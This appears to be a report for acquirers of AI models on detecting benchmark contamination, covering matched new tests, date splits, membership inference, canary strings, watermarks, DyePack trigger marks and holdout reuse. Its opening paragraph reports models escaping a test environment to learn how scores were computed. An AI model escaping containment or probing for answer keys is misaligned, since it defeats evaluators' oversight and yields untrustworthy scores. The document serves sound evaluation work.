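Evaluators have mostly worried about people leaking test items, but in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that this happened shortly before NIST announced its new program. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that the agents' behavior seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation calculated their scores.

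An evaluator therefore has to consider that the model under test may look for the answers. Confidentiality agreements bind people and companies, so they don't stop a model from reading a file it can access. The contract should make someone responsible for keeping the answer key and grading program inaccessible to the model, and for telling the acquirer if the model accesses either one. In that case, the acquirer should discard the score, even if the vendor's employees never saw any of the questions.

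## Released models compared on old and newly written tests

An evaluator can look for contamination without the vendor's help by writing new questions like those in an old public test and giving both sets to the same model. A model that scores 85% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones may have memorized some of the old ones, but the evaluator has to rule out the possibilities that the new questions were harder and that the gap is due to chance.

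### Matching the new questions to the old

GSM8K is a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that the company Scale AI wrote to resemble GSM8K. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and used no language models. They matched the format by requiring whole-number answers and only basic arithmetic. To match the difficulty, they used the same mix of short and long solutions and discarded problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. After all the checks, they kept 57% of the 2,108 problems they had written.

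The researchers then tested how closely the new problems matched the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. With only 14 annotators, this timed comparison could easily have missed a small difference in difficulty. Two older models, trained only on data from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets.

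Among the newer models, the largest drop in score on the new problems was 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models showed a drop at almost every size. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. The most capable models showed little or no drop.

Developers of the models with no gap between old and new test scores might have filtered their training data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues doubt this, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap. That model could probably solve the problems whether or not it had seen them. A model that would score 95% on a test it had never seen can gain at most 5 points by memorizing it, so the lack of a gap on an easy test is weak evidence that the model never saw it. An acquirer should use questions that good models often get wrong.

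If public and held-out questions are not carefully matched, models can score lower on the public ones, the opposite of what contamination would produce. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 held-out ones, and 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions. The reported range of 1.5 to 6.3 points accounts for variation in which models were tested, but not in which 30 questions became public. *AusClinBench* does not present the comparison as a test of contamination.

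One remedy is to give both the old and new questions to a model known not to have been trained on either. *CoEval* (2026) describes a small model trained to memorize 200 public science questions. It scored 26 points higher on those questions than on new ones. A model that had not been trained on them also scored about 10 points higher on the old questions, so only the other 16 or so points were evidence of memorization.

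### Sorting questions by date

Some tests regularly get new questions, so an evaluator can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date of its newest training data. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) did this in *LiveCodeBench* with programming problems from contest websites. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, released in September 2023, solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September.

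There were only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so monthly scores are noisy, but a drop this large is very unlikely to be chance. Several other companies' models had fairly steady scores over the same period, which suggests the later problems were not much harder. Scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, were also mostly stable. The likely explanation is that DeepSeek's training data included LeetCode problems. Mistral's Codestral had a smaller drop, from 36.5% on problems published through January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones, which is harder to interpret.

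A date comparison can mislead if the comparison models are a poor match for the model being tested. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compared GPT-5 with models that had 2025 cutoffs. Those models improved about 12 points more than GPT-5 did on problems published after September 2024. The paper treats this gap as a sign that the two groups were following different trends, although it could look like contamination in GPT-5. The comparison models might also have trained on some of the later problems.

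The right answers can also change over time. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on medical cases published after their cutoffs than on the full set, by at most 4 points. The drop could come from memorization of old cases or from outdated medical knowledge. Both are concerns for a hospital, but outdated knowledge is no reason to suspect the vendor of training on the test.

A model can answer a forecasting question without predicting anything if its training data includes the outcome. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports accuracy up to 26 points higher on questions whose outcomes fell before the model's training cutoff. Without those questions, cloud models' lead over locally run models shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%. An acquirer relying on the full test could have paid for a cloud model whose advantage came mostly from past outcomes in its training data.

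### Asking a model to finish the question

MATH-500 is a public set of 500 competition problems on which Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models score well. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
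| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the unfinished MATH-500 problems. It completed none of the newer ones, though it should have completed some if it were just good at guessing how math problems end. This is strong evidence that it had memorized much of MATH-500. The result doesn't show how many points memorization added to its score on the complete problems, since it could have solved some of them anyway.

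The same researchers used this finding to explain why rewarding Qwen's answers at random during reinforcement learning raised its MATH-500 score. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards produced no reliable improvement. The researchers concluded that the training had helped the model retrieve answers it already remembered. A vendor could therefore raise a contaminated score by retraining the model, without giving it any more test items.

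### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of memorized fixes and faulty grading. Its reviewers examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. The memorization and faulty grading make each other worse. Some graders required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair could fail, but a model that remembered the original repair would know the name.

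The test has about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the total. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so many of the remaining points were on tasks where memory helped more than skill.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, kept the same bugs but disguised the surrounding software by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, went from 46.8% to 35.6%. Renaming lowered scores the most, while rewording the task description made little difference.

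To check that the disguise had not made the work harder, the researchers tried it on 110 bugs reported after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 bugs (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the model would have solved only four or five fewer bugs if the disguise had cut its score by the same proportion as before.

Part of the drop may also come from ordinary familiarity with popular software. An agency that uses Django, one of the programs in the test, benefits from a model that knows Django well. For an agency with its own private code, the disguised score is probably a better guide.

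Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, removed tasks that a model had probably seen, based on whether the model recognized the software and whether the repair was still in the public code at the model's cutoff. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, this lowered the top ten entries' scores by more than 20% of their original values. The reduction was 40% for 2023 models and 5% for 2025 models. But the remaining tasks are those whose repairs later disappeared from the code, and they may differ in difficulty from the removed tasks.

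OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. By October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reported that this test had faulty tasks too. A team of 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the test's 731 public tasks and making repairs, and the cleaned version has 642 tasks.

### Predicting the old score from other models

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) criticized the GSM1k comparison because it had no statistical test and the two sets of problems might differ. Their method, ConStat, compares a model's results on the old test with its results on a reference test, which can be a reworded version, a set of new questions or a different test of the same skill. It uses other models to correct for differences in difficulty between the two tests.

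Suppose a model scores 60% on the reference test. ConStat finds where that score ranks among the reference models, then looks up the score at the same rank on the old test. In the paper's example, the predicted score is 37%. If the model actually scores 72%, the estimated inflation is 35 points. In symbols:

inflation = S_old − H(S_ref), where H(x) = F_old⁻¹(F_ref(x))

S_old and S_ref are the model's scores on the old and reference tests. F_ref(x) is the share of reference models scoring x or lower on the reference test, and F_old⁻¹ converts that share into a score on the old test. ConStat smooths H into a curve, then repeats the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to see how often chance could produce the gap.

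Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models that they had deliberately contaminated. It detected 60 of them when the reference test used new questions. When the reference test used reworded questions instead, it detected 41 of the 46 models trained on the original wording. They also ran ConStat on publicly released models and estimated that Mistral's first 7-billion-parameter model scored about 8 points too high on GSM8K.

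ConStat can give a false alarm if the two tests have different formats. Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its results on another math test predicted. The researchers suspected that format caused the gap, because the other test required an immediate multiple-choice answer, while GSM8K lets a model work through the problem first. ConStat also measures inflation only relative to the reference models, so it will detect none if the tested model and the reference models have all memorized the old test equally.

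An acquirer would need to run perhaps twenty reference models on its new questions. It should choose models it can download and run on its own computers, because using models on twenty companies' servers would expose the questions.

### How large the gap must be

Suppose an acquirer gives a model 500 old and 500 new questions and its accuracy is near 80% on both. Chance affects both scores, so the standard error of the gap is

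√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 2.5 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 5.0 points, and the acquirer cannot distinguish a smaller gap from chance at the usual 95% level. The acquirer has an 80% chance of detecting real inflation if the inflation is about 2.8 standard errors, or 7 points.

| Questions in each set | Smallest gap that counts as more than chance | Inflation detected four times out of five |
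|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 points | 16 points |
| 500 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 5 points |
| 3,000 | 2 points | 3 points |

In the earlier example, memorizing a quarter of the test raised the score by 5 points. With 500 questions in each set, this comparison would miss a gain of that size about half the time. Writing more new questions helps only up to a point, because chance in the score on the 500 old questions can still account for 3.5 points.

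Repeating the same questions doesn't make up for having too few of them. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics contest with 30 problems in the set used. Each model answered every problem four times, and the margin of error was calculated by counting all the answers separately. That margin shows how much a score might vary on the same problems, but 120 answers to 30 problems are less informative about performance on other problems than answers to 120 different ones. With 30 old and 30 new problems, a single model's scores on the two sets would have to differ by about 20 points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance.

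Rewording each old question reduces chance error because the evaluator compares two versions of the same question. If a model gets one version right and the other wrong in 10% of 500 pairs, a gap of about 3 points is unlikely to be due to chance. But rewording can change the difficulty. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reports that clean models scored about 21 points lower on reworded questions from HellaSwag, a common-sense test, because the wrong answers had become harder to reject. The comparison also failed to detect models trained on the reworded versions.

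### Pass marks and rankings

Contamination matters less for choosing between bidders if it raises all their scores equally. Xiao and Cheng reanalyzed the ConStat results for 47 public models and found that rewording the questions moved no model more than three places in the ranking. *GIM* (2026), a newer test whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, also ranked 47 model configurations almost identically on its public and private questions. These results are less reassuring for a contract with a fixed pass mark, because equal inflation could push every bidder over it.

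Some recent models appear to have gained much more than others from leaked test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives models no credit for questions it identifies as leaked. Under this scoring, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.17 to 68.55 and from first to last among four models, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base fell only from 77.95 to 76.48.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the adjustment cut another model's best score from 98.78 to 25.76. This is probably too harsh, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions on its own, so the adjusted scores are better read as low estimates of the models' ability. Still, an acquirer choosing between these four models would have good reason to retest them on new questions.

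### What a gap leaves unexplained

Even a large, well-measured gap does not show that the vendor meant to cheat. The vendor might have collected the test by accident, trained on very similar questions or kept the version of the model that scored best. Zhang and colleagues found one of the largest GSM8K gaps in a model that assigned the test questions a fairly low probability, which suggests it had not memorized their wording. They suspected it had instead learned the reasoning steps from its developers' artificially generated training data. Another group of models had a few GSM8K questions in its published training data but showed almost no gap.

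A gap between two average scores also doesn't show which questions leaked. It is a good reason to ask for the training records or a way to check the model for particular questions, and an acquirer would need one of these to confirm a suspicion that the vendor broke a ban on training with test items.

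## Experiments on finding test items in a model's training data

Researchers have looked for traces of particular test items in a model's training data and behavior. They have also planted marks in tests before releasing them. To measure how well a method works, they usually train a model on known test items and check whether the method finds them.

A method's detection rate is the share of contaminated models or items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags. A vendor facing a penalty will want to know the false positive rate.

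### Searching the training data

The simplest method is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. Researchers call a run of *n* words or word pieces an n-gram. OpenAI treated a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3, and a shared run of 50 characters as contamination for GPT-4. The search requires access to the training data but not to the model. A match is easy to explain to a judge because the evaluator can put the two passages side by side.

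Searching training data for matching text can miss test items that have been reworded. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an arithmetic problem in which "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" becomes "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The answer and the reasoning stay the same, but a search for ten shared words in a row misses the reworded problem.

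Training on reworded questions can raise a score almost as much as training on the originals. Yang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on reworded versions of two public tests. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on the MMLU exam and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K arithmetic. These are extreme cases, since training went through the MMLU questions 16 times.

The researchers tried several search methods on pairs of MMLU questions, half reworded copies and half unrelated. The ten-word search caught none of the reworded or translated copies. It also raised false alarms, since two algebra questions about different theorems can match just because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

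The paper's own method uses a program to pick the training texts closest in meaning to each test item, then a strong language model to judge whether any of them is a reworded copy. On the MMLU pairs, the method scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a method catches every copy and raises no false alarms. With one candidate for each of 500 test items, a person would have at most 500 pairs to check, which is manageable.

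Yang and colleagues also ran this search on public training sets. In CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises that an OpenAI model generated, they found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in the HumanEval test.

Some matches are a matter of judgment. For example, one pair of GSM8K problems differs only in the names and numbers, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is contamination. A contract that relies on such a search should specify in advance whether matches like this count.

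### Membership inference and the Min-K% score

If the vendor keeps its training data secret, an evaluator can try membership inference, judging from a model's behavior whether a text was in its training data. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities for the training text, so a text whose tokens get unusually high probabilities may have been in the training data. The evaluator needs these probabilities, which a vendor's servers may not provide.

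Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a popular version called Min-K%. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Their score is the average log probability of the least probable *k* percent of tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

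The sum covers only those least probable tokens, and E is how many there are. Shi and colleagues found that 20% worked best.

Suppose a test question has ten tokens, so the score uses the two lowest probabilities. If these are 0.10 and 0.20, their natural logarithms are −2.30 and −1.61, and the score is their average, −1.96. A second question whose two lowest probabilities are 0.01 and 0.05 scores −3.80. With a cutoff of −3, an evaluator would flag the first question as training data but not the second. But the first question might score higher only because it uses more common words. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to misclassify unseen text of this kind.

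Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a dataset they built from Wikipedia pages about events. Pages from before 2017 stood for training data, and pages from 2023 onward stood for unseen text. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" also describes an experiment in which a model was trained further on text that included items from four public tests. Min-K% separated those items from similar unused ones with an average AUC of 0.86. The result depended heavily on the size of each training step. With steps a tenth as large, the AUC for one of the tests fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

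### Why membership inference does worse in fair tests

WikiMIA had a serious flaw, because its two groups of pages came from different years. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a simple program to tell the groups apart using only word counts and no language model. Its AUC was 0.99, far higher than Min-K%'s, and its most useful clues were years such as 2014 and 2023. A method could therefore do well on WikiMIA by detecting a text's date, whether or not the model had trained on that text.

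Removing such clues is difficult. Meeus and colleagues examined a set of old books from one of their earlier studies, in which they had matched the two groups by publication year. The word-count program still sorted the books almost perfectly, because the website that supplied them had changed its standard introductory text. After they cut the first and last tenth of each book, the AUC was still 0.89.

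A fairer comparison draws both groups at random from the same collection. Duan, Suri and colleagues did this in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), using Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection with a portion left out of training. They tried five methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters. No method reached an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except computer code. Across the whole collection, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.52 for the largest model.

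Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why it is hard to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. First, developers train large models on enormous collections of text, usually going through them about once, so most texts leave little trace. Second, unseen texts share many phrases with the training data. In Wikipedia articles that were not used for training, an average of 32.5% of seven-word runs also appeared in the training set. The researchers also found that when they changed a few tokens in a training text, the detection methods often rated it as more likely to be unseen than a text that really was unseen.

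More computing power helps only somewhat. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used one of the strongest known methods, which compares the suspect model with many reference models that the evaluator trains. The AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, on models of up to a billion parameters. Few agencies could afford to use this method on a commercial model.

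Pooling evidence from many documents is more promising. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that membership inference can work this way, and a test with hundreds of items is a natural candidate for it. But pooling also strengthens any bias in the comparison. If the public items are slightly easier to predict than the secret ones, a large enough test will make it look as if the vendor trained on the public items even if it didn't.

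AUC can also make a method seem more useful than it would be in a dispute. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommends measuring how many training texts a method identifies at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. At a rate of 5%, an evaluator would wrongly flag about 25 items in a 500-item test that the model never trained on.

For a commercial model, nobody outside the vendor can measure that rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the evaluator would need to know how the same model would behave if the vendor had left out the disputed text. That would mean retraining the model without the text, probably many times. Comparing the disputed text with other unseen texts isn't an adequate substitute, because the model may find it more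 predictable for reasons other than having trained on it.

Researchers give the example of a model whose developer removed every Harry Potter book from the training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an invented name, because the data would still include reviews and fan sites. Removing a published test from the training data leaves the same problem, since people discuss its questions online.

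Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how an accused company could challenge membership inference in court. The method often flags unseen texts that closely resemble training texts, so the company could show the judge several such mistakes. The dispute would then be about the method's reliability instead of the company's conduct.

### The ordering test

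*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical test based on the order of items in a test file, which is usually fixed. A model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which, and so assign that order a higher probability than other orders. If the order is random, a model that has never seen the file would do this only by chance.

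The evaluator joins all the items in their published order and records the probability the model gives to the whole text. The evaluator then shuffles the items many times and repeats the measurement. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme from a model that never saw the file, is

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

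With 99 shuffles, p is 1/100 if the published order beats them all and 8/100 if seven shuffles beat it. For a clean model, the published order is one of 100 random orders, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. The evaluator doesn't need to know anything about the vendor's training data or have another model for comparison.

A p-value of one in a million would take about a million shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also split the file into about 50 pieces. For each piece, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from the log probability of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. This version can produce very small p-values with a few dozen shuffles per piece.

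Researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten test files, most with about 1,000 items. Their detection method gave p-values below one in ten billion for all seven files that appeared at least ten times, but missed all three that appeared only once. In a second experiment, it caught some files that appeared two or four times, and the researchers put the threshold for reliable detection at about four copies.

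They also tested released models, including Llama 2 and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, on eight public tests and found little sign of contamination. The main exception was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions. They rightly treat this result with caution, since with nearly 40 comparisons there was about a 4% chance of getting at least one p-value that low even if no model was contaminated.

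*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same method to tests in many languages and reported contamination in every model it examined except Google's Gemma base model. These results are harder to trust if the test files were not in random order. XQuAD, one of the tests reported as contaminated, has several questions about each paragraph. Any model will assign a higher probability to a file that keeps those questions together than to a shuffled version, even if it never trained on the file. The Gemma base model's result is some evidence that question order doesn't explain the findings, but a random order would have ruled that out.

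An acquirer can easily avoid this problem by shuffling its test file before sending it to anyone and keeping a record that it did so. The ordering test will still miss reworded items. It is also of little use for questions that an evaluator sends to the vendor's servers one at a time, because the vendor never receives them as a file.

### Canary strings and random selection

A canary string is a random code that the owner of a text adds to it so that a model trained on the text may learn the code. Zhang, Das and colleagues show how to use one to prove that a model was trained on the text. The owner picks the code at random from a large set. Later, an evaluator measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to the code and ranks it against the alternatives in the set.

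If a model is clean, meaning it has never encountered the real code, every code in the set was equally likely to be the real one. The chance that the real code ranks among the top *k* is therefore at most *k* divided by the number of codes. If it ranks in the top 10 of 10,000, the false positive rate is at most 0.1%. This holds for any clean model, however the vendor trained it.

The code has to be meaningless, or people might repeat it elsewhere and a model could learn it without training on the test. An honest vendor can also search its training data for the code and remove the file that contains it. But the limit on false positives doesn't guarantee detection, because a model that trained on the code once may not have memorized it. Oren and colleagues likewise could not detect files that their model had trained on once.

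An evaluator can get similar proof from random selection, without adding anything to the questions. Suppose the evaluator writes 1,000 questions, picks 500 at random and sends only those to the vendor's servers. A later model that was not trained on those 500 should predict the two halves about equally well. The evaluator can compare the gap between the halves with the gaps for 999 other random splits. If the gap for the actual split is the largest, the p-value is 0.001.

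Choosing at random which questions the vendor receives avoids the main weakness of comparing old questions with newly written ones. The method would also count reworded copies as contamination, as an acquirer wants. It still needs token probabilities, unless the evaluator compares the number of correct answers instead, which is less likely to detect a small effect.

### Watermarked questions

In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used a language model to reword test questions and add a watermark, a statistical pattern that runs through a text without readers noticing it.

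For each token in a question, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green". The model that rewords the question favors green tokens, so they make up more than half of the finished text. In one science question, 73% of the tokens were green, and the question still read normally.

To check a model, the evaluator runs it on the watermarked questions and records its most likely next token at each point. About half of these tokens are green if the model has not trained on the questions, and slightly more if it has. In one experiment, about 24,900 of 47,000 predictions (53%) were green, which is 13 standard deviations above the 23,500 expected by chance (one standard deviation is 108).

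Sander and colleagues trained billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens and added three watermarked tests to the training data. The table gives the p-value and the gain in score, which was measured with the questions in a different format from the one used in training.

| Times each test appeared in training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.3 points, p = 0.001 | +3.1 points, p = 0.06 | +5.1 points, p = 0.000002 |
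| 8 | +9.5 points, p = 0.000003 | +9.9 points, p = 0.00003 | +10.2 points, p below 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2 points, p below 10⁻¹² | +24.9 points, p below 10⁻¹² | +23.5 points, p below 10⁻¹² |

The method detected gains of about 5 points, the size of the gain in the earlier pass-mark example, on two of the three tests. The evidence was weakest for ARC-Challenge, which has the least text. A 500-question test would probably have even less text and so give weaker evidence.

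These results come from experiments with a strong watermark. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that Sander and colleagues' test missed contamination when the watermark was weaker and each question appeared four times, while the rival method detected it.

Rewording can also damage a question. In one physics problem, the smaller rewording model left out information needed for the answer, so a person has to check every reworded question. The test also works best when the suspect model and the rewording model divide text into the same tokens. To run it, the evaluator needs the suspect model's weights or the vendor's help.

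### DyePack

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) marks test files so that training on them can be detected from the model's answers alone, much as banks sometimes hide dye packs among banknotes to mark stolen money.

The test's owner writes several unusual phrases, called triggers, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", and adds each one to a group of questions. For each trigger, the owner draws an answer letter at random and marks it as correct for every question in the group, whether or not it is. The owner then puts these questions in the same file as the real ones. A model that trains on the file may learn to give the planted letter whenever the trigger appears.

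To check a model, the evaluator finds its most common answer for each trigger and counts how many match the planted letters. With ten answer options, a clean model has a 1 in 10 chance of matching each letter. The number of matches follows the binomial distribution, so with eight triggers the chance of at least seven matches is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 0.00000073

or about 1 in 1.4 million. A clean model that always answers "A" when it is unsure doesn't upset this calculation, because the owner drew the letters independently. This is why the method needs several triggers. With only one, two of the five clean models in the experiment matched the planted letter by chance.

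Cheng and colleagues trained five open models on marked versions of two multiple-choice tests, for one pass through each file. With eight triggers, every contaminated model matched at least seven of the planted letters, and no clean model matched more than one. The method also worked on open-ended questions, with planted opening phrases instead of letters. Llama 2 had the weakest results on these questions, matching four of six phrases, which a clean model would have a 0.13% chance of doing.

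These models were trained directly on the test, which leaves a stronger trace than a file mixed with trillions of other tokens. Detection also worked less well with smaller files. The exact calculation limits false accusations, but Cheng and colleagues do not guarantee that the method will catch every contaminated model.

DyePack is best suited to a test file that the vendor receives with answers, such as the developer's test set. It won't help with questions that an evaluator sends to the vendor's servers without answers, because the vendor never receives the planted letters. A watermark or random selection can cover those questions. The evaluator must leave the marked questions out of the score, and should add them to the real questions rather than replace any.

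### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments are a poor guide to current reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a question.

Reinforcement learning on test questions can teach a model to solve them without making their wording more predictable. Min-K%, the ordering test and canary strings all depend on that predictability, so they could miss this kind of contamination. Meeus and colleagues explicitly left models trained by reinforcement learning out of their review, and the experiments on watermarks and DyePack did not include this kind of training either.

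Newer papers on detection have not solved these problems. *Gap-K%* (2026) proposes another score based on token probabilities, but one of its two tests is still WikiMIA, more than a year after Meeus and colleagues exposed that test's flaw. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports average scores for Min-K% of about 56 to 62 on original text and 53 to 58 on paraphrases, where random guessing would score 50. Both papers test models from 2023 or earlier.

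DyePack may work better when a vendor trains on test data with reinforcement learning. Training on a marked file would reward the planted answers, so the model could learn to give them. But the planted answers are usually wrong, and a model that reasons carefully might rarely choose them, so someone needs to test DyePack in this setting before an acquirer relies on it.

### Using the results in a contract dispute

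Planted marks suit a contract better than methods applied afterward because the acquirer draws the marks at random. The false positive rate follows from that draw, so an expert can calculate it without seeing the vendor's training data. With membership inference, the evaluator must choose a cutoff and perhaps a reference model after the dispute has begun, and the vendor can challenge each choice.

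Before sending the file, the acquirer can also commit to the marks, the statistical test and the p-value that will count as a breach. It writes these in a record, adds a long random string so that nobody can work out the marks from the record's hash, and then gives the vendor that hash. If a dispute arises, a neutral expert can check that the record still matches the hash. The acquirer can also give each bidder or subcontractor a differently marked copy, which helps to show whose copy leaked.

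A p-value is not the probability that the vendor is innocent, although Sander and colleagues describe theirs roughly that way. Suppose one vendor in 1,000 trains on the test, and an evaluator checks all 1,000 with a method that catches every guilty vendor and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. The evaluator will flag the guilty vendor and, on average, one innocent vendor. A contract that imposes a serious penalty should therefore require a much smaller p-value or supporting evidence, such as training records.

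Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept a model's word-for-word reproduction of a long passage as proof that it was trained on the passage, provided the passage is distinctive and the prompt doesn't reveal it. Neither this nor a gap between old and new scores shows that the vendor meant to cheat.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because small amounts of contamination often leave no detectable trace and later training may weaken any trace that exists. Deliberate concealment can also defeat several of these methods.

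| Method | Access needed | Kind of proof | Suitability in a contract dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for shared words | Training data | The matching passages | Strong if it finds a match, but it misses reworded items |
| Search with a language model as judge | Training data | Similar passages for a person to compare | Good if the contract defines a close copy |
| Min-K% and other membership inference | Token probabilities | A score with no known false positive rate | Poor, though it may justify a request for records |
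| Ordering test | Token probabilities for long texts | A p-value, if the file's order was random | Good for whole files that appeared several times in training |
| Canary string | Token probabilities | An exact limit on the false positive rate | Good if the model memorized the code |
| Random selection of questions | Token probabilities or answers | A p-value from the random draw | Good for questions sent to the vendor's servers |
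| Watermarked questions | Weights, or the vendor's help | A p-value based on a secret key | Good for long tests, weaker for short ones |
| DyePack | Answers only | An exact false positive rate | Best for a file that the vendor receives with answers |
| Word-for-word reproduction | Answers only | The reproduced passage | Strong for long, distinctive items |

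## How often a held-out set can be reused before its scores mislead

A vendor that has never seen a test item can still fit its model to the test, and detection methods will find nothing. Each score gives the vendor a little information about the items, and the vendor uses the score to decide what to change next. Researchers call the result adaptive overfitting.

Reusing a held-out set inflates scores partly because the vendor keeps the version with the best score, which may be best by luck. If ten versions all have a true score of 80%, the highest score among them on a 2,000-item test will be about 1.4 points too high on average. This inflation can grow each round if the vendor builds each version on the last.

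Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing a holdout set can inflate its scores even when the data contains nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random yes-or-no label, and kept half the records as a holdout set. A simulated analyst looked for numbers that seemed to predict the label in both halves, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set but only 50% on fresh data. The seemingly sensible step of checking each number against the holdout set had inflated the holdout score.

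### Counting what the vendor could learn

An evaluator can limit this damage by telling the vendor less. Suppose an acquirer has 2,000 items drawn at random from the work it cares about and expects to test ten successive versions of a model. How far could any version's score be from that version's true score?

For a version that the vendor finished before any testing, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score on *n* items is wrong by more than ε:

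chance ≤ 2 × e^(−2ε²n)

If there are N such versions, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most N times as large. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2N / 0.05) / 2n )

With ten finished versions and 2,000 items, ε is √(5.99 / 4,000), or 3.9 percentage points. The formula gives a wider margin than the usual standard error because it holds for any true score.

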